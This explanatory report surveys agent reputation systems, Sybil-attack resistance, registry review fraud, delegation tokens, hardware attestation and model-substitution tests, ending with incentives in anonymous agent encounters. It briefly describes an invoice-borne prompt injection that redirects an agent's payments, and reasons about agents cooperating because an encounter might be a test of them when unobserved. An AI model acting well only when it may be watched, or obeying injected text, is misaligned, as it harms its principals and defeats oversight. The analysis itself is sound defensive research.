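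Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, cheating is at least as attractive when the agent keeps its old record as when it has to start afresh, as long as the old record is still better than a newcomer's. They also solved the full model numerically, with a fee of 0.06 and θ = 0.7, and measured the share of possible records at which cheating was the best choice. This share was generally smaller when cheats had to restart, and it tended to shrink as deposits grew and as agents became more patient.

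A marketplace should therefore make one proven theft outweigh many good ratings. In an average, 400 paid invoices would outweigh the theft. Once a theft has made a cheat's name worthless, the cheat will take a new one, so the deterrent is then the dues that the market charges newcomers.

Customers in this model assign work based on an agent's record, without considering how much a trusted agent could take from them. They also see accurate ratings, but in practice an agent with many accounts can distort its ratings by reviewing itself.

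### Reviewing oneself under other names

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many names, for example to review itself. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarizes the two basic results. In the first, the computer scientist John Douceur showed that an open network can't prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Participants know each other only through messages, and one machine can send messages under a thousand names. A network could require actors to solve a hard puzzle for each name they use, but this limits each actor to one name only if all actors have similar computing power and solve the puzzles at the same time.

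The other result concerns the formula that turns ratings into scores. A formula is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom, and how, and not on the names involved. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric formula can withstand Sybil attacks, except trivial formulas such as one that gives everybody the same score.

To see why, suppose a marketplace has a hundred agents and the bicycle maker's account has the highest score. A cheat opens a hundred new accounts and has them rate each other in exactly the pattern of the original hundred. The network now consists of two identical halves, and a symmetric formula gives matching accounts the same score. The cheat's copy of the bicycle maker's account therefore scores as high as the original.

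Limiting the influence of each name doesn't solve this. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) describes a system that bounds the damage from each dishonest user it admits, but the bound is too loose to discourage an attacker who can create many users.

False reviews also make restarting easier. An agent has a reason to behave well if restarting means seven rounds of honest work to win back its customers, but not if it can fake the same record on its first day.

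### What the agent registries contain

ERC-8004, the draft standard for agents on blockchains, represents each agent by a numbered token that its owner can transfer, and files reviews under that number. Almost anybody can review any registered agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and review on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders, with no registration file, an invalid one, or a valid one that listed no service.

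| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews by suspects | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
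| Of these, agents with any review left after removing suspects | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for suspect reviewers by tracing each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder. A new wallet needs some of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it funds before it can post a review. They treated wallets with the same funder as a possible group. After they removed the reviews by these groups, about 6,000 of the 34,461 reviewed agents still had reviews.

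A shared funder is weak evidence on its own, since a currency exchange may be the first to fund thousands of unrelated customers. The groups' behavior strengthens the case. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the chain's total.

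The purpose of these reviews is less clear. On Ethereum they look like advertising. Among agents that also had other reviews, the suspect ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by about 16 points for agents that listed a service. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9 points, and on Base they barely changed it. Reviews on Base were spread evenly over working agents and empty registrations, which fits an automated script better than a campaign for particular agents.

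The registry's only rule against self-review bars an agent's owner or authorized operator from rating it, and an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Reviewers may attach proof that they paid for a service, but the registry doesn't check it. At least 98.7 percent of reviews on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, reviews with a supposed proof of payment were as likely to come from suspects as reviews without one were.

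The registry can also compute a plain average, a symmetric formula that is especially fragile. Reviewers may enter almost any number. The most reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single new review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if the registry limited scores to between 0 and 100, one extra perfect review would be enough in the median case to push an agent's average above 90. Posting a review on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents.

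The standard's specification warns against averaging over all reviewers and expects users to choose whose reviews to count. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to help users choose don't exist yet. They recommend that the registry require proof of a real transaction for each review, cap the influence of reviewers with a common funder, and make influence more expensive when more money depends on the score.

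### Ratings that start from the buyer

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric formulas, which treat at least one participant differently from the others, do resist Sybil attacks. These formulas usually start from somebody the user already trusts and follow links outward. A cheat can still copy the whole network, including the starting point, but the calculation begins at the real starting point, so trust reaches the copy only if somebody in the real network is linked to it.

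Earlier systems such as SybilRank spread trust through social networks, starting from accounts known to be honest. They assume that honest users are well connected to each other and have few links to fake accounts. Some of these methods fail against attacks at the edges of a network, where honest users have few connections.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments as the links. Suppose the bicycle maker has paid a mapping service $4 and is looking for a translation service. Another buyer, Ines, has paid $8 to the same mapping service and $8 to a translation service. A third buyer, Bo, has paid $1 to each.

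Each payment acts like a pipe that can carry as much water as the amount paid. The translation service's rating is the most water that can flow to it from the bicycle maker, through the mapping service and then through Ines or Bo. The pipes through Ines and Bo can carry 9 between them, but the pipe from the bicycle maker to the mapping service can carry only 4, so the rating is 4.

Now a cheat sets up a rival translation service and a thousand fake buyers, each of which pays the rival $1,000. The money never leaves the cheat's own wallets, so this costs only transaction fees. The rival's rating is 0, because no pipe connects the mapping service to the fake buyers. The fake buyers can create one only by spending real money at the mapping service. If they spend $3 there in total, no more than 3 can flow through them, however many there are. Ramji and colleagues prove that a cheat who spends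 m dollars at honest providers can't raise its rating above m.

The simple version of this rating often produces ties, because every provider that gets more than the bicycle maker's pipe can carry ends up with a 4. In the test, 78 percent of buyers had several candidates tied for this reason. Anduin therefore has two looser versions. One gives Ines and Bo a separate copy of the first pipe, which makes the rating 4 + 1 = 5. The other widens the shared pipe in proportion to the number of buyers who use both services, here from 4 to 8, which makes the rating 8. The limit of m also holds for these versions.

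### Testing the ratings on 66 million payments

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 66.1 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system that lets a program pay for a web request when making the request. The payments came from 162,882 buyers on 16 blockchains and totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

The researchers computed ratings from 90 days of payments, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following month. Only 813 buyers paid an established provider they had never used before. These buyers had an average of about 380 candidates to choose from. The researchers also calculated the minimum a cheat would have to spend to put its own service at the top, or in the top 25, of all 813 lists.

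| How the rule ranks providers | Buyer's next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by buyers who share a provider with the user | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with the user | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin with the widened pipe | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted choices about as well as the best simple rule and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Manipulating it cost $8,259, or 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. First place by number of buyers was very expensive because one provider was far ahead of the rest, but a place in the top ten cost $848.

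An attack on a single rich buyer is much cheaper. The largest of the 813 had spent $12,612, and a cheat could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 percent of that amount. The attack is worthwhile if the cheat expects to steal more than $291. The net cost may also be lower than these figures, because the cheat receives mapping data or whatever else it bought from the honest providers and might have a use for it.

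The test measures whether a rating predicts buyers' choices, which may be bad ones. It also provides little evidence about newcomers. The 813 buyers were 0.6 percent of those active in the 90 days, and most of the others bought nothing in the following month. A buyer with no past payments gets no ratings, and a new provider has no rating until a buyer connected to the user has paid it.

The security proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. It also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the cheat's service, since such a payment would reflect real work. Anduin therefore makes it expensive to fake a reputation, but it offers no protection against an agent that earns one honestly and then uses it to cheat. The payments from that agent's customers were real, and they continue to count in its favor until they leave the 90-day window.

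### Limiting how much a cheat can take

A different approach is to accept that some agents will cheat and limit how much they can take. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses the same idea of flow to decide whether a payment may go ahead. Each link in the network is an amount of trust that one agent extends to another. A buyer can pay a provider 5 only if the paths from the buyer to the provider can together carry at least 5 of unused trust. The system reserves that trust until the buyer reports how the job went.

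- After a good report, the system releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link of 5 from the buyer to the provider.
- After a neutral report, or if the buyer doesn't report in time, it releases the trust and adds nothing.
- After a bad report, it destroys the reserved trust.

Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to accounts that belong to a cheat. Every payment from an honest agent to the cheat must pass through one of those two links, so honest agents can never have more than 20 units at risk at once. The limit stays at 20 even if the cheat adds fake accounts that extend 1,000 units to each other. In a test with 10,000 fake accounts, the limit didn't change, while rules that added up good reviews or reported sales would have allowed 10,000 times as much.

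Reserving trust also deals with forks. Trust that supports one open payment isn't available for another, so a hundred copies of an agent can't all use the same good record at once. An account with a single record needs the same limit on open deals, and reserving trust applies that limit to all of a cheat's names combined.

AgentValve refuses many honest payments when the trust network has few links. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transfers and tried 100 payments on it. For 44 of them, no set of paths had enough trust. Even with the most generous limits on the length and number of paths, only half of the payments went through. On a simulated network of 8,192 agents with many more links, every payment went through. A typical payment also costs between 4 and 21 cents to approve at the Ethereum prices they used. That is too much for purchases with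 a median price of one cent, so AgentValve suits larger payments, where there is more to steal.

The system's guarantee depends on some agents, called TrustRoots, being honest, because they supply the network's first trust. A new provider can get trust from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. A cheat that pays 10 for 10 of trust and then steals 10 gains nothing. But if its victims don't notice the fraud in time to complain before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the cheat can use it to steal another 10.

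Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by giving bad reports on honest work. They first have to gain trust by paying honest providers. For each unit they pay, they can destroy at most one unit of trust on every later link in a path, so a system that allows paths of up to 16 links limits the damage to 15 times what they paid.

The limit of 20 caps the amount at risk at any one moment, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't cap losses over time. Good reports also raise the limit. A provider that does 100 worth of honest work for satisfied buyers gains 100 of new trust, and can then accept another 100 in payments and deliver nothing. If its fee was 0.1 per unit, it earned 10 from the honest work and can take up to ten times that by stealing. Whether the theft is worth the lost business still depends on how much the provider cares about later rounds.

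## Identity and attestation systems: what each one restores

Limits on open trust work even when nobody knows who is behind an account name. Identity systems go further and try to let a customer find out who or what is using the name. An attestation, a signed statement that others can check, may show that the party controlling the name is the same as last week, that a certain company authorised the agent, or that a certain program is running. People call all three "agent identity", but each restores a different part of reputation.

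| System | What a successful check shows | Record | Link | Stake | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key or registered domain | The same party still controls the name | No | From acts to a name | Only if the name is costly to replace | No |
| Delegation credential | A certain principal authorised the agent | No, but it can say where the log is | From the name to a principal | Yes, if the principal has something to lose | Only if the agent reads it |
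| Hardware attestation | Certain software and weights are running | No | From the name to a configuration | No | It can show that the prompt mentions the log |
| Test for model substitution | The answers look like those of the advertised model | No | Weakly, from the name to a set of weights | No | No |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person with no other name here | No | From any later name back to the first | Yes, because a bad name is hard to drop | No |

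The record column is almost empty. Somebody still has to write down what the agent did.

### The first proposals

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would hold a unique identifier and any useful facts about the instance, including a description of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of instances that it created or that created it. The proposal was modeled on aircraft tail numbers, which inspectors can use to look up a plane's maintenance history.

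An instance soon ends, so its ID is useful for reputation mainly because it links that instance to others. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone company stores the ID of each agent that calls, and investigators follow the IDs back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find them by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

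An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Encryption, digital signatures and a cryptographic link between the ID and each message address these attacks. They don't stop a user from pasting an old conversation into a new instance, which then continues the work without a recorded link to the old one. They also don't ensure that the information in the ID is accurate, and descriptions of AI systems can go out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

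*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who authorised the agent. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company, from certification, which vouches for how the agent works. An ID can support both.

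### A rush order with every check in place

Suppose the bicycle maker's agent wants 200 sets of brakes by Friday and promises to pay early in return. Under the scheme of South and colleagues, the order comes with three small signed files called tokens.

1. The purchasing manager logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token about her.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider. The agent's token describes the system and its limitations.
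3. She signs a delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.) It says what the agent may do, for example order up to $5,000 worth of parts, and when the permission expires.

The supplier's software checks the signatures, the dates, and whether the order is within the permission. If the money doesn't arrive, the supplier knows whom to pursue.

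Cheating is still possible at this stage. The company may be a week old and have no assets. A verifiable legal-entity identifier, a signed credential based on a company's entry in a global register, would show that the company exists, but not that it can pay or that its owners haven't abandoned other companies before. The company may also have worded the permission to cover orders but not promises about payment dates, so that it can disown any such promise later. Suppliers should therefore insist on seeing permission for the specific promise they are relying on.

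That permission is harder to write than a spending limit. South and colleagues recommend formal rules about which resources an agent can use, because software can enforce those exactly. Plain-language instructions cover more situations, but a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently from the person who wrote it. Asking the manager to approve every doubtful case doesn't solve this, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

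Next, the supplier checks that the agent controls its name. Agent Name Service is an open specification that ties an agent's name to an internet domain and enters registrations in a public log. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a check confirms the domain, whether the registration is current, and whether the other party holds the right key. Each application sets what the agent may do. The public log lists registrations and does not record whether anyone was paid.

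A valid signature doesn't show how many copies of an agent are using the same token. A hundred copies could each order $5,000 worth of parts from a different supplier, unless a bank, a marketplace or the identity provider keeps a running total and refuses orders that would push it over the spending limit.

An outsider can also turn an honest agent against its principal. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, notes that OAuth can confirm a valid token and the right permissions without stopping an attacker from steering the agent towards the wrong target. For instance, hidden text in an invoice could make an agent with payment authority send the money to a thief's account. If the agent hires sub-agents, they need some of its authority too, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists trust along such chains among the problems still to be solved.

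### What hardware attestation measures

The supplier now knows who authorised the order but not what is running. The bicycle maker may have registered a careful model and switched to a cheap one. Hardware attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects its contents from the rest of the machine, including the operator's other software. A typical check works like this:

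1. As the protected area starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the model's weights, and it can do the same for the system prompt, the controlling code and the list of tools.
2. The supplier sends a new random number, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.
3. The chip puts the hashes and the random number in a report and signs it with a private key that the operator can't extract. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key.
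4. The supplier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hashes with published values for the configuration it expects.
5. The report also contains the key for the encrypted connection. Without this, the operator could show a report from an honest machine and answer from a different one.

The supplier no longer has to trust the operator's word, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Somebody must also publish the correct hashes and let outsiders inspect the software that serves the model. A developer can publish the hash of its weights while keeping the weights secret.

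The protected environment slows a model only modestly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced output by 3 percent and delayed the first word by 11 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced output by 15 percent. They concluded that the main obstacle is getting providers to adopt the protected environment.

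### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a configuration but doesn't show whether it is any good. A model that cheats suppliers has a hash, as does a system prompt that instructs an agent to pay everyone late. A matching hash becomes useful when somebody has tested that exact configuration or kept a record of its conduct.

A certifier could do the testing, but certifiers also need oversight. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, now TrustARC, which awarded privacy seals to websites and often didn't carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

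The hash also covers only what the protected software measured, not the supplier's next message, a document the agent opens an hour later, or an outside tool that somebody else runs. If an accounting service gives the agent a due date that is too late, the agent will pay the invoice late even though its hash hasn't changed. A dishonest buyer can use the same gap deliberately by having an attested, scrupulous agent negotiate the order and an ordinary program in the accounts department decide whether to pay.

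Hu and colleagues want to bind an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They acknowledge a "granularity problem" but don't resolve it, and it is especially awkward for memory. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent saves a note after every order. If the configuration hash includes the notes, each order wipes out the agent's record of 400 payments. If the hash leaves them out, a false note that a supplier has agreed to wait ninety days will change the agent's conduct without changing its hash. A workable compromise might be to hash the parts that rarely change and keep a signed log of the rest, though someone would have to review the log.

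If the bicycle maker discloses its system prompt, a supplier can use attestation to verify that the prompt mentions the public log and includes an instruction to protect the company's standing. This is some evidence that the agent is aware of both, which the other systems can't provide.

A provider can also use cryptography to prove, without special hardware, that it ran the right computation. Cai and colleagues judged that the strictest kind of proof, which reveals nothing about the inputs or the weights, had substantial overhead for large models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) is an attempt to make proof-based auditing practical while keeping the provider's model confidential. It is also meant to catch providers that bill for more text than they processed, which customers can't detect from the answers alone.

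### Testing a model from outside

Most customers see only a model's answers, so a provider can advertise one model and send some requests to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested the obvious ways to detect this, and most worked badly.

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance, scoring between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, when the substitute was the same model with more coarsely rounded weights. Earlier work had reached about 98 percent for telling entirely different models apart.
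- Asking the model what it was produced its family name at best. Questions about its size or rounding succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and a prompt telling a model that it was Llama often made it say so.
- Standard exams barely separated the versions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a broad knowledge test, and its rounded version scored 77.8.
- A statistical comparison of many answers could detect some complete substitutions in larger models. When the provider substituted only a fifth of the answers, detection fell to about 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate.

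Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word gave a stronger signal, but providers can withhold these probabilities. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Newer tests do much better. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer would be from that model. Honest providers choose different settings, which tend to make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first corrects for any shift in the whole batch and then counts the answers that still look out of place. Even if a substitute model writes only a tenth of the answers, a few of them will be answers the genuine model would hardly ever write.

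With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, *API-TAIL* raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time at each of 26 honest services. When a substitute gave a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and the median was 99 percent. The worst case was an older version of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary settings. The test never detected this version when it gave a tenth of the answers, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7 percent of the time when it gave a quarter. When another company served the same older version, the test detected it 69 percent of the time at a tenth of the answers.

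An alarm is a reason to test again before accusing anyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers substitute models, the test catches 99 percent of them, and every honest provider triggers false alarms at the worst observed rate. The test then flags about 50 dishonest providers and 66 honest ones. After a second, independent test of that group, about 49 dishonest providers and 5 honest ones would still be flagged.

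*AgentProv* (2026) checks a model's identity by its tool calls instead of its text. It puts the model in prepared situations, records which tools it calls, and compares the pattern with that of a trusted copy. It detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs it tried. The paper argues that text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers that add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* handles this problem by treating such prompts as legitimate settings.

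These tests help the bicycle maker more than its suppliers. The bicycle maker can send its model provider 200 questions, but a supplier sees only a few orders from an agent whose prompt it doesn't know, and may have no trusted copy of the model to compare them with. *API-TAIL* also needs the model's weights, which many developers don't release. Suppliers still benefit indirectly, because the tests can help the bicycle maker catch a cheap substitute model that would misread due dates and cause unintended late payments.

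### Recording how the order ended

By Friday the brakes have arrived, and the supplier reports whether the early payment arrived. If the supplier kept the delegation token and the attestation report, it can identify both the principal and the configuration in its entry. A marketplace needs both to keep separate records of honesty and competence. The delegation token can also include the address of the log, so the agent and the supplier both know where the outcome will be recorded.

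A cheat can still attack this last step. The bicycle maker may falsely claim that the brakes were late, and the supplier may threaten a false complaint to get a discount. A bank could confirm when the money arrived, but not who was to blame. Accomplices with genuine identities can also trade with one another and leave good reviews. Registries could group reviewers by attested identity as well as by funder, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, but that wouldn't rule out a ring of real people.

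And the bicycle maker may simply pay every invoice until a big enough one comes along. All its signatures and hashes would be genuine.

### One name per person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real human being who hasn't already received one, without revealing who it is. It is the modern counterpart of the unreplaceable pseudonym. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that the credential doesn't identify any AI system by itself, so a marketplace would combine it with a delegation token. A person could then run a thousand agents that all share that person's record.

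Such a system doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a marketplace bars known cheats for good, and recognises a cheat returning under a new name with probability s. At δ = 0.8, a trader's future business is worth 4. Cheating in one deal gains 1 and costs 4s on average, so honesty pays if the marketplace recognises at least one returning cheat in four. Cheating in n deals at once gains n, so honesty then requires

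4s ≥ n.

If an agent has three deals open, the marketplace must recognise three in four returning cheats. If it has five open, even recognising every returning cheat isn't enough. The marketplace therefore still needs to limit how many deals an agent has open, even with better identification.

Credential lending remains the other weak point. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that an active trader may hesitate to lend her credential because the borrower could ruin her reputation, but someone who never intends to use the marketplace has no reputation there to lose. Making lenders pay for what borrowers do would give them something to lose, provided they have money and a court can make them pay. Companies need separate treatment, since a person with one credential can found several.

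### What is in use and what is still a draft

As of December 2026, most of the working parts are older systems adapted for agents. OAuth and OpenID Connect are in wide use, and recent NVIDIA chips support protected execution. On 15 September, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced final guidance on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse. The guidance applies to tokens in general. The ERC-8004 agent registries have been running on Ethereum since January, as Zhang and colleagues note, though the standard is still a draft.

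Standards specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. Agent Name Service's published specifications are drafts. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) describes a registry that would issue standard login tokens to agents, and it has a companion draft on hardware attestation. That version was due to expire on 24 November. *AID-1* (2026), which expires in March 2027, starts from the premise that model names, account credentials and keys don't establish a trusted identity by themselves.

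The IETF's working groups haven't settled what they are identifying. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on the organisation's 127th meeting, where two groups discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. A separate session dealt with tracing what agents do under delegated authority. NIST is also still setting out principles, in a series of blog posts that began in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

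Governments are mainly commissioning studies and considering bills. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other safeguards depend. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering legal personhood for companies run by AI agents, along the lines of the A-corp, and that a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July. So a supplier today could check a signature and a company's registration, but a complete chain from the principal to an attested configuration and a recorded outcome would have to be assembled from separate parts, some of them unfinished.

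### Advance constraints or somebody who can pay

Hu and colleagues think that most of this effort is misdirected. They argue that identity schemes label a wallet, an address or a registered name without verifying what is behind it. The tail number works for aircraft because airframes are physically stable and modifications require new certification, but neither is true of agents. A good score would then lead customers to trust an agent more than they should, and would shift attention from operators, whom governments can regulate, to a number that nobody is accountable for.

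They want to make reputation unnecessary by constraining agents before any harm occurs. They propose binding identity to configuration, monitoring agents continuously for deviations from their declared behaviour, and having software restrict or stop an agent as soon as it deviates.

Hadfield and colleagues defend identifying agents, drawing on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulators. They propose that each agent register with a third party that knows its principal. Counterparties would see only a pseudonym, but could ask the registry to trace it if something went wrong, much as police trace a licence plate. A separate profile would list the agent's models, permissions and test results. To show why identification is needed, they cite an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI, but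 if an attacker wanted to stay hidden, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

On this view, an agent's identifier matters because it leads to the person who chooses what runs under it. If the bicycle maker loses its good name whenever its agent cheats, it has a reason to choose carefully what it runs, even if suppliers never learn what that is. Hu and colleagues' objection is therefore strong against bare wallets and names, but much weaker against delegation from an identified principal with assets.

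Their own remedy also depends on identity and reputation. A monitor can't check an agent against its declared behaviour unless the declaration is reliably linked to that agent. Customers also need a reason to believe that the monitor works and that its operator isn't taking bribes. They would then rely on the reputations of a few monitoring companies and chip manufacturers instead of those of thousands of agents. That may well be an improvement, since these are lasting firms with much to lose.

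Resetting an agent's whole reputation after every change would also do damage. If the bicycle maker updated its software weekly, it would owe a newcomer's dues every week. With only two or three deals between updates, a single round of dues would no longer deter cheating.

Constraints are clearly better when people can state the rule in advance and software can enforce it. If the bicycle maker places the money with a neutral party that releases it on delivery, the supplier needn't care whether the agent is honest about payment. A spending cap limits the loss if an attacker hijacks an agent, which can happen even to one with a spotless record. But no program can tell at delivery that the brakes will wear out in a month. The bicycle maker needs to know how long the supplier's earlier brakes lasted, and the supplier needs to expect that future buyers will hear how long these last.

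The balance also depends on who governs the environment in which agents interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can impose whatever constraints it likes, and a shared marketplace can require identified principals and deposits for entry. On the open internet nobody can require either, so agents without principals will persist as long as enough counterparties are willing to deal with them. If such agents multiply, as Hu and colleagues expect, binding agents to principals will protect the counterparties that insist on it but change little for the rest of the network.

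### What identification costs honest users

Tying agents to people creates a record of what those people want. Flanagan describes someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her own visits to airline websites would reveal much less. If several services can link her agents, they can piece together her health, finances and plans. Chan, Wei and colleagues add that less anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

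Hadfield and colleagues propose "pairwise" pseudonyms, which in identity systems normally means a different pseudonym for each counterparty. This prevents two suppliers from discovering that they deal with the same company and from sharing information about whether it pays. Reputation depends on that link, so the registry would have to restore it. For example, the registry could tell a supplier that the principal behind a pseudonym has two upheld complaints without revealing who the principal is. It would then hold everyone's private information and reputation, which would make it valuable to thieves and governments.

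Requiring IDs can also exclude people. Someone who runs a model on her own computer has no AI company to issue an ID, so she could lose access to services that demand one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest free, automatic registration, like the service that gives websites their security certificates. That would give her access, but free IDs that anyone can replace at will would bring back whitewashing. Strictly limited IDs avoid that problem but may exclude people who lack official documents.

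Both camps of identity designers respond by asking for less identification when less is at stake. Hadfield and colleagues compare opening a bank account, which requires identification, with paying in cash, which doesn't. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would focus on IDs for large financial transactions and for agents that contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. A seller that asks for payment first has little reason to know who is making a one-cent purchase.

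## Unrecorded one-off encounters: which reasons to cooperate remain

If people identify their agents only when enough is at stake, agents will make many small deals anonymously. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent meets another agent in a chat room that gives every visitor a random name. Each has a list of freight prices that the other could use. An agent that checks and sends its list loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, while an agent that sends invented prices loses nothing. Both agents send at the same moment. The room then deletes the messages and the names, and both instances end. A principal may later notice that the prices were false, but it will never find out who sent them.

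In the strict sense, an encounter is unrecorded and one-off if it meets four conditions:

- No record: nobody who could later reward or punish either side learns what it did.
- No link: nothing connects the act to a lasting name, a configuration or a principal.
- No later dealings: the two sides won't meet again.
- No stake: the decision-maker has nothing to lose later from how others judge the act.

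The shopkeeper had reason to cheat once he lost either his ledger or the name over his door. When all four conditions hold, the act cannot change how others treat anyone later.

Few real encounters qualify. An apparently unrecorded one may have consequences after all for any of these reasons:

- Logs: the room deletes the messages, but a model provider or the other principal may keep a copy.
- Later training: if a developer trains its next model on the transcript, the act affects how later instances behave.
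- Liability: if the false prices cause a large loss, a court may trace them and make the principal pay.
- Testing: the other agent may belong to a developer who wants to see what the model does when it thinks nobody is watching.

Even a small chance that an encounter is a test can give an agent reason to cooperate. Suppose that chance is t, and that defecting in a test would lose the agent L in things it cares about. Defecting gains 1 if the encounter is real, so cooperating is at least as good when tL ≥ 1 − t. If L is 10, t must be at least about 9 percent, and if L is 100, about 1 percent. This reason is causal, so it holds under causal decision theory (CDT).

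### Reasons that work through effects

Without reputation, a correlation between the two choices could still justify cooperating, and so could caring about what happens to the other side. If an agent values each unit of the other's payoff at k units of its own, cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, which it values at 2k. It should therefore cooperate when k is at least 1/2. This reason holds under causal decision theory, because sending the list helps the other side.

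Game theorists would say that such kindness changes the game. In Binmore's *Game Theory* (2007), payoffs cover whatever a player wants, not just money. At k = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4 against a cooperator, while against a defector cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

Two instances that work for the same principal, such as the bicycle maker, are in a similar position. Whenever one helps the other, the bicycle maker loses 1 and gains 2, so both should cooperate if they care about its total. This holds even if they reason differently. Two instances of one model may reason identically and still have opposed goals if one works for the bicycle maker and the other for its rival.

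A developer may also have trained the agent to deal honestly with everybody. The developer had causal reasons to do this, since customers avoid models that cheat, but those reasons lie outside the encounter. An agent that values honesty for its own sake has a causal reason to be honest here too, while one that is honest only out of habit cooperates without any further reason. Either way, the agent loses 1 to every cheat it meets.

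### Correlation and reciprocity

Now take an agent that cares only about its own side's payoff and has no such training. Its choice may still be evidence of what the other agent is choosing. It pays 1 if it cooperates and receives 2 if the other does, so its expected payoffs are

cooperating: −1 + 2 × P(other cooperates, given that this agent does)

defecting: 2 × P(other cooperates, given that this agent doesn't).

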